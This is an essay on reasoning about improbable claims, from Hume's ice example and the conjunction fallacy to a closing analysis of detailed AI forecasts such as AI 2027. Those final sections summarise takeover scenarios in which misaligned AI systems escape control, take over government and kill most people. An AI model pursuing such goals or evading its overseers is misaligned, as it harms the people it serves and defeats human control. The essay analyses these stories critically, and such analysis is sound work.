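Hume's critics raised cases of people who rejected true reports because of what they already knew. John Locke tells of a king of Siam who believed everything the Dutch ambassador told him about Europe until the ambassador said that water in his country sometimes became so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. "Now I am sure you lie," the king replied. Hume added a similar story to the 1750 edition of his *Enquiry*, about an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost.

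Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly" and that it would take very strong testimony to convince him. He also says that ice did not conform to the prince's experience but was not contrary to it, which is close to what Price later said about miracles. Earman reports that many commentators, from Campbell on, have found this distinction sophistical. If water turning solid is not contrary to the experience of someone who has only seen it liquid, it is hard to see why a dead man's return to life is contrary to ours.

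In a footnote, Hume explains that experience has to be uniform when all the circumstances are the same. People in Sumatra had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they could not be sure what it would do there. Earman replies that circumstances are never exactly the same, so we have to know which of them matter. The prince did not know that temperature mattered in this way, and people discover such things only by investigating. Appealing to the experience of all mankind would not help either, because if human beings first lived in the hot climate of Africa, then at one time nobody had seen ice.

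By the definition used here, the report of ice conflicted with the prince's background knowledge if that included the belief that water is always liquid. But he and his subjects had only checked that water is liquid in hot countries. The report conflicted much less with this narrower belief, which the ambassador did not deny, so the prince could have accepted the report and kept almost everything he knew about water.

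He could still have been right to hesitate. Suppose he gives hard water a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and thinks that a traveller is 1,000 times as likely to describe it if it exists as if it does not. One traveller's report raises the probability to about 9 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to about 99 per cent. So he could reasonably doubt the first traveller, even though that traveller was telling the truth, and believe the second. A claim that conflicts with background knowledge needs more evidence, but the background knowledge may be wrong.

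The result depends on the prior probability, which comes partly from analogy. Earman points out that the prince must have seen steam condense and molten metal harden as they cooled, so he had some reason to think water might harden too. Hume thought analogy counted against freezing, because water freezes suddenly instead of thickening gradually as it cools. Earman doubts that such arguments can separate ice from miracles, since someone could equally find an analogy for resurrection in people who nearly die and recover.

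Earman also argues that Hume faces a dilemma. If uniform experience makes a law certain, then the prince could never have learned about ice from other people. If it makes the law only very probable, then a miracle differs from a marvel only in degree, and enough testimony could establish either. Vanderburgh and Millican both deny that Hume meant certainty, and Millican cites a 1761 letter in which Hume says that a weaker proof gives way to a stronger one. This is a good defence of Hume's consistency, but it accepts Earman's second alternative, which makes conflict with background knowledge a matter of degree too.

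### Choosing the cases to compare

The reply that "some number always wins" depends on which past cases we compare with the new one. Among all the tickets in each past draw, one won. But ticket 4,817,203 may have lost every draw so far, so its win would go against uniform experience if we looked only at that ticket. Philosophers call the set of cases we compare against the *reference class*.

We can make almost any event look ordinary or unprecedented if we are free to choose its reference class. No earlier Grand National had ended with Foinavon winning after a pile-up at the 23rd fence, but outsiders had won races before and horses had fallen. Hume imagines that Queen Elizabeth dies, is buried for a month, and then returns to rule England for three more years. We could make even this look ordinary by calling it an unexpected recovery, since doctors see unexpected recoveries fairly often.

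We avoid this by grouping cases that seem alike in whatever affects the outcome. The machine treats every ticket number the same way, so we can group the tickets. Death greatly changes the chance of recovery, so we shouldn't group Elizabeth with the sick. But grouping cases this way requires knowledge of causes, and the prince went wrong because he didn't know that cold was one of them. When a possible cause is new, people can reasonably disagree about which past cases are relevant.

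The choice of group also affects our estimate of the probability of a false report, and so how far we trust witnesses. Earman expects religious enthusiasts as a whole have often mistaken other things for miracles. But he imagines witnesses who think faith should not rest on miracles and who are determined to keep false ones out of the record. These witnesses might rarely make that mistake.

We also have to decide how probable a claim must be before we accept it. Earman counts a miracle as credible once it is more likely than not. Vanderburgh thinks this threshold is too low even for ordinary beliefs, and that Hume would have wanted a higher one for more extraordinary claims. A higher threshold may be justified when a mistake would have serious consequences. But the posterior probability already takes the low prior into account, so raising the threshold just because the claim was improbable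 counts the same improbability twice.

When a claim conflicts with background knowledge, we still have to work out which belief to give up. Suppose a lottery removes unsold tickets before the draw. Its sales list shows ticket 9,204,518 as unsold, but the lottery confirms that this number won. Staff may have forgotten to remove the unsold tickets, or a shop may have sold the ticket without recording the sale, in which case the draw worked properly and the sales list is wrong. To choose between these explanations, we have to compare how often staff forget to remove unsold tickets with how often shops fail to record a sale.

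## Why detail costs a forecast more than a report

A newspaper that prints 6-17-21-28-37-42 after a lottery draw would have printed different numbers if the result had been different. A friend who names the same six numbers a week before the draw would have named them whatever the result, so the prediction is only a guess, with a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of being right.

We learn something about the draw from each number in the newspaper's report, but each number added to the prediction only gives it another way to be wrong. In the figures below, we assume that the newspaper misreports one result in 100.

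| Numbers named | Chance that they all come up, if a friend predicts them | Chance that they all came up, if the newspaper's result includes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 | at least 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 78 | at least 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 921 | at least 99% |
| 6 | 1 in 13,983,816 | 99% |

If the newspaper adds that the winner is a nurse from Leeds, the whole story is slightly less likely to be true than the numbers alone, because the reporter may have got the job or the town wrong. Reporters make such mistakes perhaps one time in 50. Adding the same detail to a forecast made before the draw lowers its probability far more, because few winners are nurses from Leeds.

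A forecaster can improve the chance of being right by predicting less. The prediction that a given lottery ticket will lose is right for all but one of the 13,983,816 possible results, so anyone can make it about next week's draw and be nearly certain, without any inside knowledge.

### Ten probable steps

The general principle is the *conjunction rule*:

probability of A and B = probability of A × probability of B if A happens

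The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A has happened. The second factor can't be more than 1, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. For a forecast with ten steps, we multiply ten factors, each of which is the probability of a step if all the earlier ones have happened. If each is 80 per cent, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

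| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A forecaster can therefore expect each step to follow from the one before and still think the whole story probably won't happen.

People can easily misuse this calculation by forgetting the words "given the earlier ones". Suppose someone predicts that a restaurant will close this year, that the landlord will find a new tenant and that the cook will look for another job. If each event has a 10 per cent chance by itself, multiplying the three figures gives one in 1,000. But the other two events might each be 90 per cent likely if the restaurant closes, and the chance of all three is then about 8 per cent.

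The number of steps also depends partly on how we tell the story. Describing the same events in twenty steps instead of five does not change how probable they are. But a critic who gives every step 80 per cent out of habit will get 33 per cent for the five-step version and about 1 per cent for the twenty-step one.

### Many improbable scenarios

Suppose an analyst predicts that a small airline will go out of business within five years. She illustrates this general claim with a scenario in which fuel prices rise, the pilots go on strike and a bank refuses the airline a loan. If this exact scenario has a probability of 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000, we still don't know how probable failure is, because the airline could fail in other ways.

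If there are 200 such scenarios, each with a probability of 0.05 per cent, and no two can both happen, we can add them up:

200 × 0.05% = 10%

If there are only two, the probability that the airline will fail is just 0.1 per cent. The analyst's scenario is equally improbable in both cases. (If some of the scenarios could happen together, the sum would count some futures twice and be too high.)

The airline's survival would also have to happen in some particular way. A 90 per cent chance of survival could be made up of 1,800 separate scenarios, each with a probability of 0.05 per cent. A detailed story in which the airline prospers can be just as improbable as the story of the strike.

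A director might wrongly dismiss the general claim because the strike scenario is far-fetched. If it is one of 200 such scenarios, ruling it out would lower the chance of failure by less than 0.05 percentage points. An investor might make the opposite mistake and believe the general claim because the strike scenario is vivid, although it contributes only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of failure.

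To avoid both mistakes, we need some idea of how many scenarios there are and how probable they are together, but we don't always have to list them. If ten out of 100 similar airlines failed within five years, that is a reason to start from a probability of about 10 per cent, even if nobody can say how this one would fail.

### When added detail makes a forecast seem more probable

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people can judge a scenario more probable than the outcome it leads to. In April 1982, they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the probability of several events in 1983. Half of the students considered "a massive flood somewhere in North America in 1983" in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The others considered "an earthquake in California sometime in 1983, causing a flood"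 with the same death toll.

That July, they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance of "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between the Soviet Union and the USA. For the other group, the question also included a Russian invasion of Poland. The table gives the average estimates. (They are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

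| Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The USA and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

In each case, the group that considered the more detailed event gave it a significantly higher probability. The differences were not huge. The participants, most of whom were professional forecasters, chose from nine categories, with 0.1 per cent just below 0.5 per cent, and adding the invasion raised their average estimate by about one category. By the conjunction rule, it should not have risen at all.

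Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland might well have led to a break in relations, which raises people's estimate that both would happen even though the invasion itself was improbable.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They asked 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was instead whether Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, only 29 per cent made the same mistake.

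Adding a motive can have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the researchers added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 per cent ranked it higher. Tversky and Kahneman warn that a lawyer who guesses at a motive may make a case more convincing by making it more coherent, although the guess can only make the full account less probable.

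They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible. They object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, because this favours an outcome reached through a sequence of likely steps over one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the Istanbul result can't be explained by people taking "a suspension of relations" to mean a suspension without an invasion, since each group saw only one version of the question. He applies the lesson to futurists, and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

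But because each group saw only one version, no individual forecaster broke the conjunction rule. Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), note that Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" only for direct tests, in which the same person judges both events. In the best-known of these tests, participants read about Linda, an outspoken, bright woman who had studied philosophy. According to *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024), 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

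Costello and Watts argue that people may reason correctly but recall with random errors. If two events are about equally probable, such errors will often make the less probable one seem more likely. These errors could explain many individual mistakes. It is less clear that they explain the averages in Istanbul, because they would have to distort estimates of the detailed event more than estimates of the simple one.

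The psychologist Ralph Hertwig has argued that the effect comes largely from the ambiguity of the word "and". He, Mellers and Kahneman tried to settle the matter together in a 2001 study, which Cheng, Fong and colleagues later repeated with 1,032 participants. The replication's results for Linda again supported Tversky and Kahneman. The replication used descriptions of people, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than that professional forecasters are prone to it.

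### Listing the ways an event could happen

The students who estimated the chance of a flood may not have thought of an earthquake in California. If so, their estimate was too low, and the question about the earthquake reminded the other students of a real danger.

Tversky and Koehler developed a theory of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability depends on the support, or apparent strength of evidence, for a description and for its alternative:

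judged probability = support for the description ÷ (support for the description + support for the alternative)

For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" should seem more probable than "death from an accident", though they mean the same thing. Tversky and Koehler call this "unpacking" the description. Unpacking the alternative makes the original description seem less probable.

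Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and "none of the above" averaged 50 per cent. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions, and they gave those three and "none of the above" an average total of 69 per cent. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31 per cent in the first group and 16 per cent in the second, although the patient's symptoms were the same.

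In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of just one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these had to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 164. When the researchers asked one group of medical students for the same patient's chance of surviving in hospital and another group for the chance of dying there, the estimates added up to 99 per cent. People therefore overestimate a specific outcome when a general category covers its alternatives without naming them, rather than overestimating every outcome they are asked about.

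But listing examples does not always make an event seem more probable. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely a cheerful eight-year-old was to hate some types of pet. The average answer was about the same with no examples (56.2 per cent) as with a typical example, such as tarantulas (57.3 per cent), but it fell to 44.6 per cent with an untypical example, such as horses.

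*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) reports the same pattern. In the six studies of *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011), Redden and Frederick found that extra detail can make an event seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of the details anyway. They suggest that a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

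These results make it hard to predict whether a list of scenarios will lead people to overestimate or underestimate the probability of the general claim. A good list may correct an estimate that was too low, but odd examples may make a real danger seem silly. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, rather than one specific diagnosis with everything else. For the airline, that would mean listing ways it could survive as well as ways it could fail.

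### Beliefs that rest on odds alone

We can make the forecast that a ticket will lose as probable as we like by adding more tickets to the lottery. Many philosophers nevertheless deny that anyone can know from the odds alone that a ticket has lost, even after the draw. *Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2017) names Fred Dretske, Robert Nozick and Timothy Williamson among them. Yet most people would say that we can learn from a newspaper that a ticket has lost, even though newspapers make mistakes far more often than once in 14 million reports.

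This comparison is slightly misleading, because someone who reads the newspaper usually knows the odds as well. If a newspaper that is wrong one time in 100 prints a different winning number, the chance that the reader's ticket won falls from one in 14 million to about one in 1.4 billion. The reader therefore has stronger evidence that the ticket lost than someone who knows only the odds.

Smith's *Between Probability and Certainty* gives an example without this problem. Only one of the hundred people at a concert bought a ticket. If all we know about Joe is that he was there, the chance that he was a gatecrasher is 99 per cent. Most people would be reluctant to punish him on this basis, and many courts would refuse. But they might well punish him if, instead of these figures, they had a witness who said she saw him climb the fence, even though her word would probably make his guilt less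 than 99 per cent likely.

Smith explains that if the witness is wrong, something abnormal must have happened, such as a lie or mistaken identity. If Joe was the one person who bought a ticket, nothing abnormal happened. In Smith's terms, evidence gives a claim "normic support" if the claim is true in all the most normal situations in which we would have that evidence. The odds against a lottery ticket don't give normic support to the belief that it lost, because a win would be as normal as any other result.

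This is similar to the difference between an outcome that is merely specific, such as a sold ticket winning, and one that conflicts with background knowledge, such as an unsold ticket winning.

Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, goes further, claiming that we are not even justified in believing that a ticket has lost. In one of his arguments, we believe from the odds alone that ticket 5472 has lost in a lottery of 10,000 tickets, and then hear a stranger say that it won. We would be justified in believing the stranger straight away. Smith takes this as a sign that our original belief had no justification for the stranger's remark to overcome.

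But the stranger's remark is strong evidence because a false remark could have named any of 9,999 other tickets. By contrast, if the urn holds 9,999 black balls and one white one, we can believe from the odds alone that a drawn ball was black. If a witness who is wrong one time in ten says it was white, the probability that it was white is still only about 0.09 per cent. A belief based only on odds can therefore remain reasonable even when a witness contradicts it.

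Smith may not accept this example, because he thinks we might sometimes be justified in believing things that are very improbable given our evidence. The white ball could be such a case on his account, since a mistake by the witness would need an explanation and drawing the white ball would not. This seems a serious drawback of his account, because anyone who acted on such reports would nearly always be wrong.

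Smith's opponents hold that a belief is justified when the risk of error is low enough, but this view has its own difficulty, the *lottery paradox*. If we may believe of each of the 10,000 tickets that it lost, it seems we may combine these beliefs and conclude that no ticket won, which we know is false. Some philosophers reply that we may hold each belief but not combine them. The conjunction rule gives this reply some support, because a conclusion that depends on many beliefs can be much less probable than any one of them.

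The two sides can still agree about the probabilities. Smith accepts that we are justified in giving ticket 5472 a 99.99 per cent chance of having lost. Forecasters who state probabilities therefore don't need to resolve this dispute.

Ebert, Smith and Durbach tested what people without philosophical training think about such cases. They recruited 500 native English speakers online for two surveys. In one, Harry has a ticket with a 1 in 14 million chance of winning and believes it has lost. Participants said whether he was justified.

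| Harry's evidence | Participants who called his belief justified |
|---|---|
| The odds | 83% |
| He watched the news, and his numbers did not come up | 96% |
| He watched the news, but then learned that a presenter had once read out the wrong results, which has a one in a million chance of happening | 89% |

The other survey also asked whether Harry knew that his ticket had lost when the odds were almost his only evidence. Participants said that he knew in only 19 per cent of answers, but called his belief justified in 90 per cent. Most people seem to share the philosophers' view of knowledge, but not Smith's view of justification.

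Ebert and colleagues expected that longer odds would make people more willing to say that Harry knew. They compared a raffle of 10,000 tickets with a lottery in which his chance of winning was 1 in 10⁸⁰. The share who said that he knew did not differ significantly, at 14 per cent for the raffle and 17 per cent for the lottery. But the share who called his belief justified rose from 82 to 97 per cent.

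A story about the lottery made more difference. When Harry read a reliable report that the Mafia had rigged the draw, reducing each ticket's chance to 1 in 100 million, 24 per cent said he knew he had lost, compared with 17 per cent when the odds were the same but the Mafia wasn't involved. This fits Smith's idea that people want more than odds, though most participants still denied that Harry knew. The second survey left out the evening news, so it doesn't show how many people would say Harry could know from a news report. Earlier experiments by John Turri and Ori Friedman did compare odds with news reports, and Ebert and colleagues consider their own results broadly in line with them.

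### What makes a detailed forecast credible

Astronomers can forecast solar eclipses in detail years in advance, including when each will begin and where it will be visible. These details all follow from the same calculation of how the Earth and Moon move, so they are not separate guesses. If the Moon were on a different course, the astronomers would make a different forecast. They have also tested their model against many past eclipses.

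Neither the astronomers nor the friend who guesses lottery numbers can observe the outcome, but the astronomers can observe its causes. The conjunction rule still applies to their forecast, though added detail lowers its probability very little because each detail is almost certain given the others.

A known plan, like a model, can support a detailed forecast. A railway timetable gives the time and platform of a train that hasn't left yet, and we can usually rely on it because the railway means to follow it. Even a lottery forecast would be credible if it came from someone who had rigged the machine. But the more steps a plan has, the more chances it has to go wrong. If each of ten independent steps has a 95 per cent chance of going as planned, the whole plan has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding.

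If we can't check a forecaster's model or plan, we can look at their past forecasts. The record must include the failures, and the forecasts must be about as detailed as the new one. A record of correctly predicting which airlines would fail does not show skill at predicting strikes and bank loans.

General forecasts are also much easier to test. If an analyst gives each of 100 airlines a 10 per cent chance of failing within five years, we should expect about ten failures, and we can learn a good deal by counting how many fail. If she instead gives detailed scenarios a 0.05 per cent chance each, she would need to publish about 2,000 of them for us to expect one to come true.

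## Detail in AI takeover and benign scenarios

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of artificial intelligence. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become so good at programming that they speed up the research that produces their successors. By late 2027 the newest system, Agent-4, is better at this research than any human. Employees then find signs that it is *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to continue.

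The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and misaligned AI systems gradually take over running the economy and the government, then kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers replace Agent-4 with systems whose reasoning they can read, and people stay in charge. The authors told Lawfare that these people are the committee members, including the president and some chief executives, so this ending is only partly benign.

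### What the detail is for

*AI 2027* says that most claims about the future are too vague. It aims for predictive accuracy but admits that it depicts "one of many possible futures". It spells out its scenario in the hope of revealing missed questions and letting people check years later who was right. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, wanted it to be concrete enough for readers to reject it and write their own version. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes this remark, rejects the scenario and presents its own version.

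Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, gives another reason in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with Daniel Filan. He says that a story feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to read it to the end. This may be true, but it conflicts somewhat with the aim of accuracy, because Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that a vivid story can make readers more confident without giving them any new reason to be.

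Lifland also explains which parts the team meant as forecasts. They tried to choose what they thought most likely for the main points, such as the timing, whether the AI systems would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. They then had to fill in many details they considered unlikely. For example, Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals they chose for the AI systems. Even the year was partly a matter of convenience. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median estimate somewhat later by the time of publication, but the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, and redating the story would have taken a lot of work.

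The authors could not simply choose the likeliest event at every point. Lifland imagines that each month has a 3 per cent chance of some extremely strange event. An author who always picks the likeliest next month will write a story in which nothing strange ever happens. Over five years, the probability of such an uneventful run is

0.97⁶⁰ = 16%

so there is an 84 per cent chance of at least one strange event. But if the author puts a single strange event into a particular month, the probability of that story is only about 0.5 per cent, even before the author says what the event is. A realistic story therefore has to include some things that probably won't happen. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have included too few.

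### Other scenarios

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a story in which an AI system called Sable escapes its makers' control and humanity does not survive. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration, not a prediction. Their general claim is that everyone will die if anyone builds *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

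*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares conflict with a superintelligent AI to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where we can predict who will win without predicting the moves. *AI 2027* uses a similar comparison to explain why its later chapters are so uncertain. Both uses are reasonable, but the prediction about who wins assumes that the AI is much stronger than we are and is playing against us. These assumptions are part of the general claim, and a story about Sable, a fictional AI, can't establish them.

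Among benign scenarios, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, gives only a few dated milestones, such as robots that may be able to do useful physical tasks in 2027. Altman's general claim is that superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for people to adapt, and will make them much better off. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, describes the benefits in more detail, including 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. This is what could happen if everything goes right, so to get the probability of the whole scenario, we would have to multiply by the probability that everything does go right, which Amodei doesn't estimate.

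The AI Futures Project published a new benign scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox explain that in it the USA and China make a deal, which each can verify, to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on making it safe. *Plan A* presents this as what should happen, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project recommends such a deal between all the major powers. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, was explicitly not a recommendation. The detail in *Plan A* therefore serves a different purpose, because a plan has to tell people what to do, and its chance of coming true depends partly on whether they follow it.

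A newer example of the darker stories is Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog in January 2026.

We can separate the general claim in each of the main scenarios from details that could easily have been different:

| Scenario | General claim | Details that could change |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Misaligned AI systems take control from people | The year, and China's theft of an OpenBrain model |
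| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone | Sable, its makers and its plan |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A short slowdown is enough for people to keep control | The 6–4 vote |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Superintelligence arrives gradually and leaves people better off | The year in which useful robots appear |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | If all goes well, AI brings decades of medical progress in a few years | Which diseases are cured first |
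| *AI 2040: Plan A* | An international slowdown would give people time to make superintelligence safe | The year 2040 |

### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, argues that the race ending requires too many unlikely things to happen. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls it a house of "improbable longshots" and writes: "If any single step doesn't transpire, the entire scenario falls apart." He supposes that there are eight such steps, each with a 5 per cent chance, and compares them to eight lottery tickets that all have to win:

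0.05⁸ = 1 in 25,600,000,000

Marcus considers 5 per cent generous. He concludes that the chance of the ending coming true within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero", and that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The outcome Marcus has in mind is the last scene of the race ending, in which bioengineered creatures resembling humans sit in imitation offices and approve of everything the AI does. He is right that this almost certainly won't happen. The story has so many details that he would be right even if each step were much more likely than he estimated.

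His figure of one in 25.6 billion is still far too low to take seriously, because it treats the steps as independent. Marcus says he assumes this for simplicity. But he also says that everything in the story rests on an early step, the arrival of AI agents that are great at AI research. If so, the later steps should be more probable once that one has happened. The total depends heavily on how much more probable they become:

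| Assumption about the eight steps | Probability of all eight |
|---|---|
| Each has a 5% chance, whatever happened before | 1 in 25.6 billion |
| Two have a 5% chance, and the other six have an 80% chance given the earlier ones | about 1 in 1,500 |
| One has a 5% chance and makes the other seven certain | 1 in 20 |

None of these rows is a forecast. If a critic estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones, multiplying the estimates is valid, and the dispute is then whether they are too low. Marcus mentions about six possible steps, including reliable agents, particular political choices and the motives of future machines, but he doesn't give a separate probability for any of them.

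Marcus also criticizes the dates. He argues that one late step would delay the whole timeline, so we probably have years or decades longer than *AI 2027* implies. That is a good reason to doubt the year in the title, but it doesn't rule out a takeover in, say, 2040. Marcus also says he can't promise that human-level AI won't arrive within ten years.

### Lifland's reply, and the steps that every route needs

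Lifland discussed objections like Marcus's in the AXRP interview, though he was not responding to Marcus. He accepts that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, and that strange details give critics more to attack because each one probably won't happen, but he thinks the detail is still worth having. He also agrees with Filan that the future will contain many unlikely details however it turns out.

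This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the race ending merely because it is specific, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely. People could defend a detailed story about almost anything in the same way, including one that illustrates a false general claim.

We can test whether an objection applies to the general claim by removing one detail at a time from the scenario and asking whether AI systems could still take control.

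| Detail in the race ending | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|
| China steals an OpenBrain model | The race could be close for other reasons |
| The committee lets OpenBrain carry on | Another company could carry on |
| The AI systems have the particular goals in the story | Many other goals could bring them into conflict with people |
| AI systems become capable enough to overpower people | They can't take control by force or by outwitting people |
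| AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend | People might use AI to seize power, but the AI systems would not seize it for themselves |
| People fail to notice or stop them in time | The attempt fails |

The story needs all six steps, but a takeover in general needs only the last three. Doubts about those three count against every takeover scenario, because a takeover can't be more probable than any step that all the routes share. If there were only a 5 per cent chance that AI systems would become capable enough by 2035, the chance of a takeover by then could not exceed 5 per cent, however many routes there were. If each of the three steps had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the limit would be 12.5 per cent.

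Marcus makes some objections of this more serious kind, which are better than his calculation and don't depend on it. He complains that *AI 2027* never explains how OpenBrain builds each new system and only says that the next one is more impressive. He also doubts that machines that predict text will develop drives of their own, or that they would choose to enslave people. If he is right about any of this, it matters for Sable as much as for Agent-4.

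### The same arithmetic for a good ending

The slowdown ending also needs a long list of things to happen. After the two endings separate:

- the committee votes to slow down
- the company brings in dozens of outside experts
- separated copies of Agent-4 contradict each other and give themselves away
- researchers build a new system whose reasoning they can read
- the president gets rival American companies to hand over most of their computing power
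- nobody on the committee uses the AI to seize power
- a new training method produces the intended goals
- the USA and China make a deal and avoid a war.

If we give each of these eight steps a 5 per cent chance and treat them as independent, this ending has a probability of one in 25.6 billion, the same as Marcus's version of the race ending. If the calculation were a good reason to rule out an AI takeover, it would be an equally good reason to rule out people keeping control of superintelligence.

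Marcus could consistently accept both conclusions, because he doubts that AI this powerful will arrive soon. He notes that his comments concern only the darker ending. The two endings are not the only possibilities, so one can become less probable without the other becoming more probable. However, it would be inconsistent to dismiss the race ending because it has many steps and then accept *The Gentle Singularity* because it seems simple. Altman says that people first need to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, and then need to make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. Each of these would involve many events that he leaves out, and would be no easier to achieve because he leaves them out.

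Others have used a version of the many-steps objection against the good ending. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but calls the race ending its only realistic path, because the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland partly agrees. He said yes when Filan asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the slowdown ending.

As with takeover, we have to ask whether every good outcome would need the same luck. Lifland says he and his coauthors tried for a while to write a good ending in which people had more than two or three months to make the AI safe, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics seem realistic. If every good outcome needed more time than competing countries would allow, that would seriously weaken the general claim that people will keep control. But those countries' unwillingness to slow down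 would not be a problem if AI turned out to be easy to align, or if progress slowed by itself.

Failing to think of a plausible story is also rather weak evidence that there isn't one. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a much longer slowdown, roughly the story its authors had previously been unable to write. They offer it as a recommendation, so it does not show that governments are likely to agree to such a deal, but it does suggest that the authors' earlier search had not covered every possibility.

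### Grading *AI 2027*

A forecast as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost certain to be wrong as a whole, so we learn more by scoring its parts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated a pace for each numerical prediction by dividing how fast the real figure had moved by how fast it moved in the story. A pace of 1 means that the world is on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast.

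These are some of the results:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |

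Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They judged that most predictions without numbers were on schedule, though they admitted that some were easy. For example, the story's description of how companies train AI systems to follow written rules was already accurate when the story came out.

The 65 per cent depends on how they combined the results. They grouped the predictions into categories and weighted each category equally, which gave figures between 58 and 66 per cent. Weighting each prediction equally instead gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they consider those less informative than predictions about what AI systems can do.

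A single prediction can be just as hard to score. One prediction concerned the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error. So progress was either slightly faster than predicted or about a third slower, depending on which curve we treat as the forecast.

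If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this gave them mid-2028 to mid-2030.

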